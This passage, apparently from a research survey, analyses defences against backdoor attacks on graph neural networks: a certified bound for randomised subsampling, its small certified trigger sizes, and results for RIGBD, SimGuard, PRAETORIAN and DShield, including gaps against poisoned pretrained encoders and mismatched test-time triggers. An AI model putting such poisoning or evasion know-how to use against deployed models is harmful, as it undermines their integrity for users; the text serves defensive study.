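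A small trigger affects few of the copies. Let $s$ be the number of node pairs in the graph, $z$ the number that each copy keeps, and $R$ the number that the attacker changes. The probability that a copy contains none of the changed pairs is

$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \bigg/ \binom{s}{z}$$

The trigger can't affect the votes of those copies, so it can turn at most a share $1-q$ of the votes. If a label originally had a share $p$, it keeps its majority as long as $p - (1-q) > 1/2$, or

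$$q > 1.5 - p$$

In practice, the defender estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies and uses a cautious lower bound. A trigger with $T$ nodes changes at most $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, so the limit on $R$ gives a certified trigger size.

The proof does not depend on how the model came to respond to the trigger, so it holds for a clean model, a model with a leftover backdoor and a model built on a poisoned encoder.

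The certified sizes are small, though. An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes and 1,953 node pairs. If each copy keeps 10% of the pairs and all copies agree, the certificate covers triggers of up to 4 nodes. A trigger with 20% of the average number of nodes has 13 nodes and can change 78 pairs. Certifying against it would require each copy to keep at most 16 pairs, containing about 8 edges, which would leave the model almost nothing to classify. In the Twitter experiments, all certified sizes were below 10% of the average number of nodes.

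Subsampling can help even where its guarantee doesn't hold. On Twitter, it lowered the ASR by 39 points and clean accuracy by 2 with triggers of 20%, but it lowered the ASR by less than one point with triggers of 30%. The model also has to train on subsampled graphs. In one comparison on Twitter, a backdoored model trained on full graphs had a clean accuracy of 43% and an ASR of 97% under subsampling. Training on subsampled graphs raised clean accuracy to 69% and lowered the ASR to 35%.

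The certificate covers changes to edges, and in these datasets a node's only feature is its degree, which the defender recalculates for every copy. The certificate would not cover an attacker who can choose other features freely. It guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, whether or not it was right.

For node classification, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested a related smoothing method against DPGBA. With this defence, the attack's ASR was still 51% on Cora and 41% on OGB-arxiv, and clean accuracy on Cora fell by 14 points. Yang and colleagues cite newer certified defences for whole graphs, including *GraphProt* (2025), which is meant to protect a model that may already contain a backdoor.

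### Which ways of surviving the tests cover

The tests of RIGBD and PRAETORIAN mostly cover the case where cleaning misses some triggers. Both defences missed some poisoned nodes but still brought the ASR close to zero. Their results against DPGBA are also relevant to clean models, because both defences reduced the ASR well below the level that removing every trigger achieved on Cora.

DShield and randomised subsampling were tested against full attacks, with triggers in both the training data and the test inputs. SimGuard's tests are closer to the clean-model case. In nearly all of them, SimGuard found every training trigger, so the final model had little or no planted backdoor, and the test-time detector handled any remaining response to the trigger.

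Backdoors in pretrained models have received much less attention. RIGBD, SimGuard and PRAETORIAN all search the defender's own training graph for signs of poisoning, but a poisoned encoder or prompt leaves none there. SimGuard's detector would have no examples to learn from, and RIGBD would treat its highest-scoring clean nodes as suspicious. Yu and colleagues, who introduced the GCBA attack on graph encoders, reported that random smoothing was ineffective against it.

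An attacker could cause the same difficulty by poisoning the data with one kind of trigger and using another at test time. If the second kind is designed for a clean model, like the injected nodes that forced a chosen label for 76% of nodes on Cora, unlearning the first kind or training a detector may not work against it. Researchers could test this by optimising nodes against a clean surrogate and using them to attack a model that RIGBD or PRAETORIAN has repaired. A defender with no training triggers to learn from could run the same optimisation on their own model and use the resulting nodes for adversarial training. Because the defender knows the true labels, this would also avoid Liu and colleagues' objection to RIGBD.
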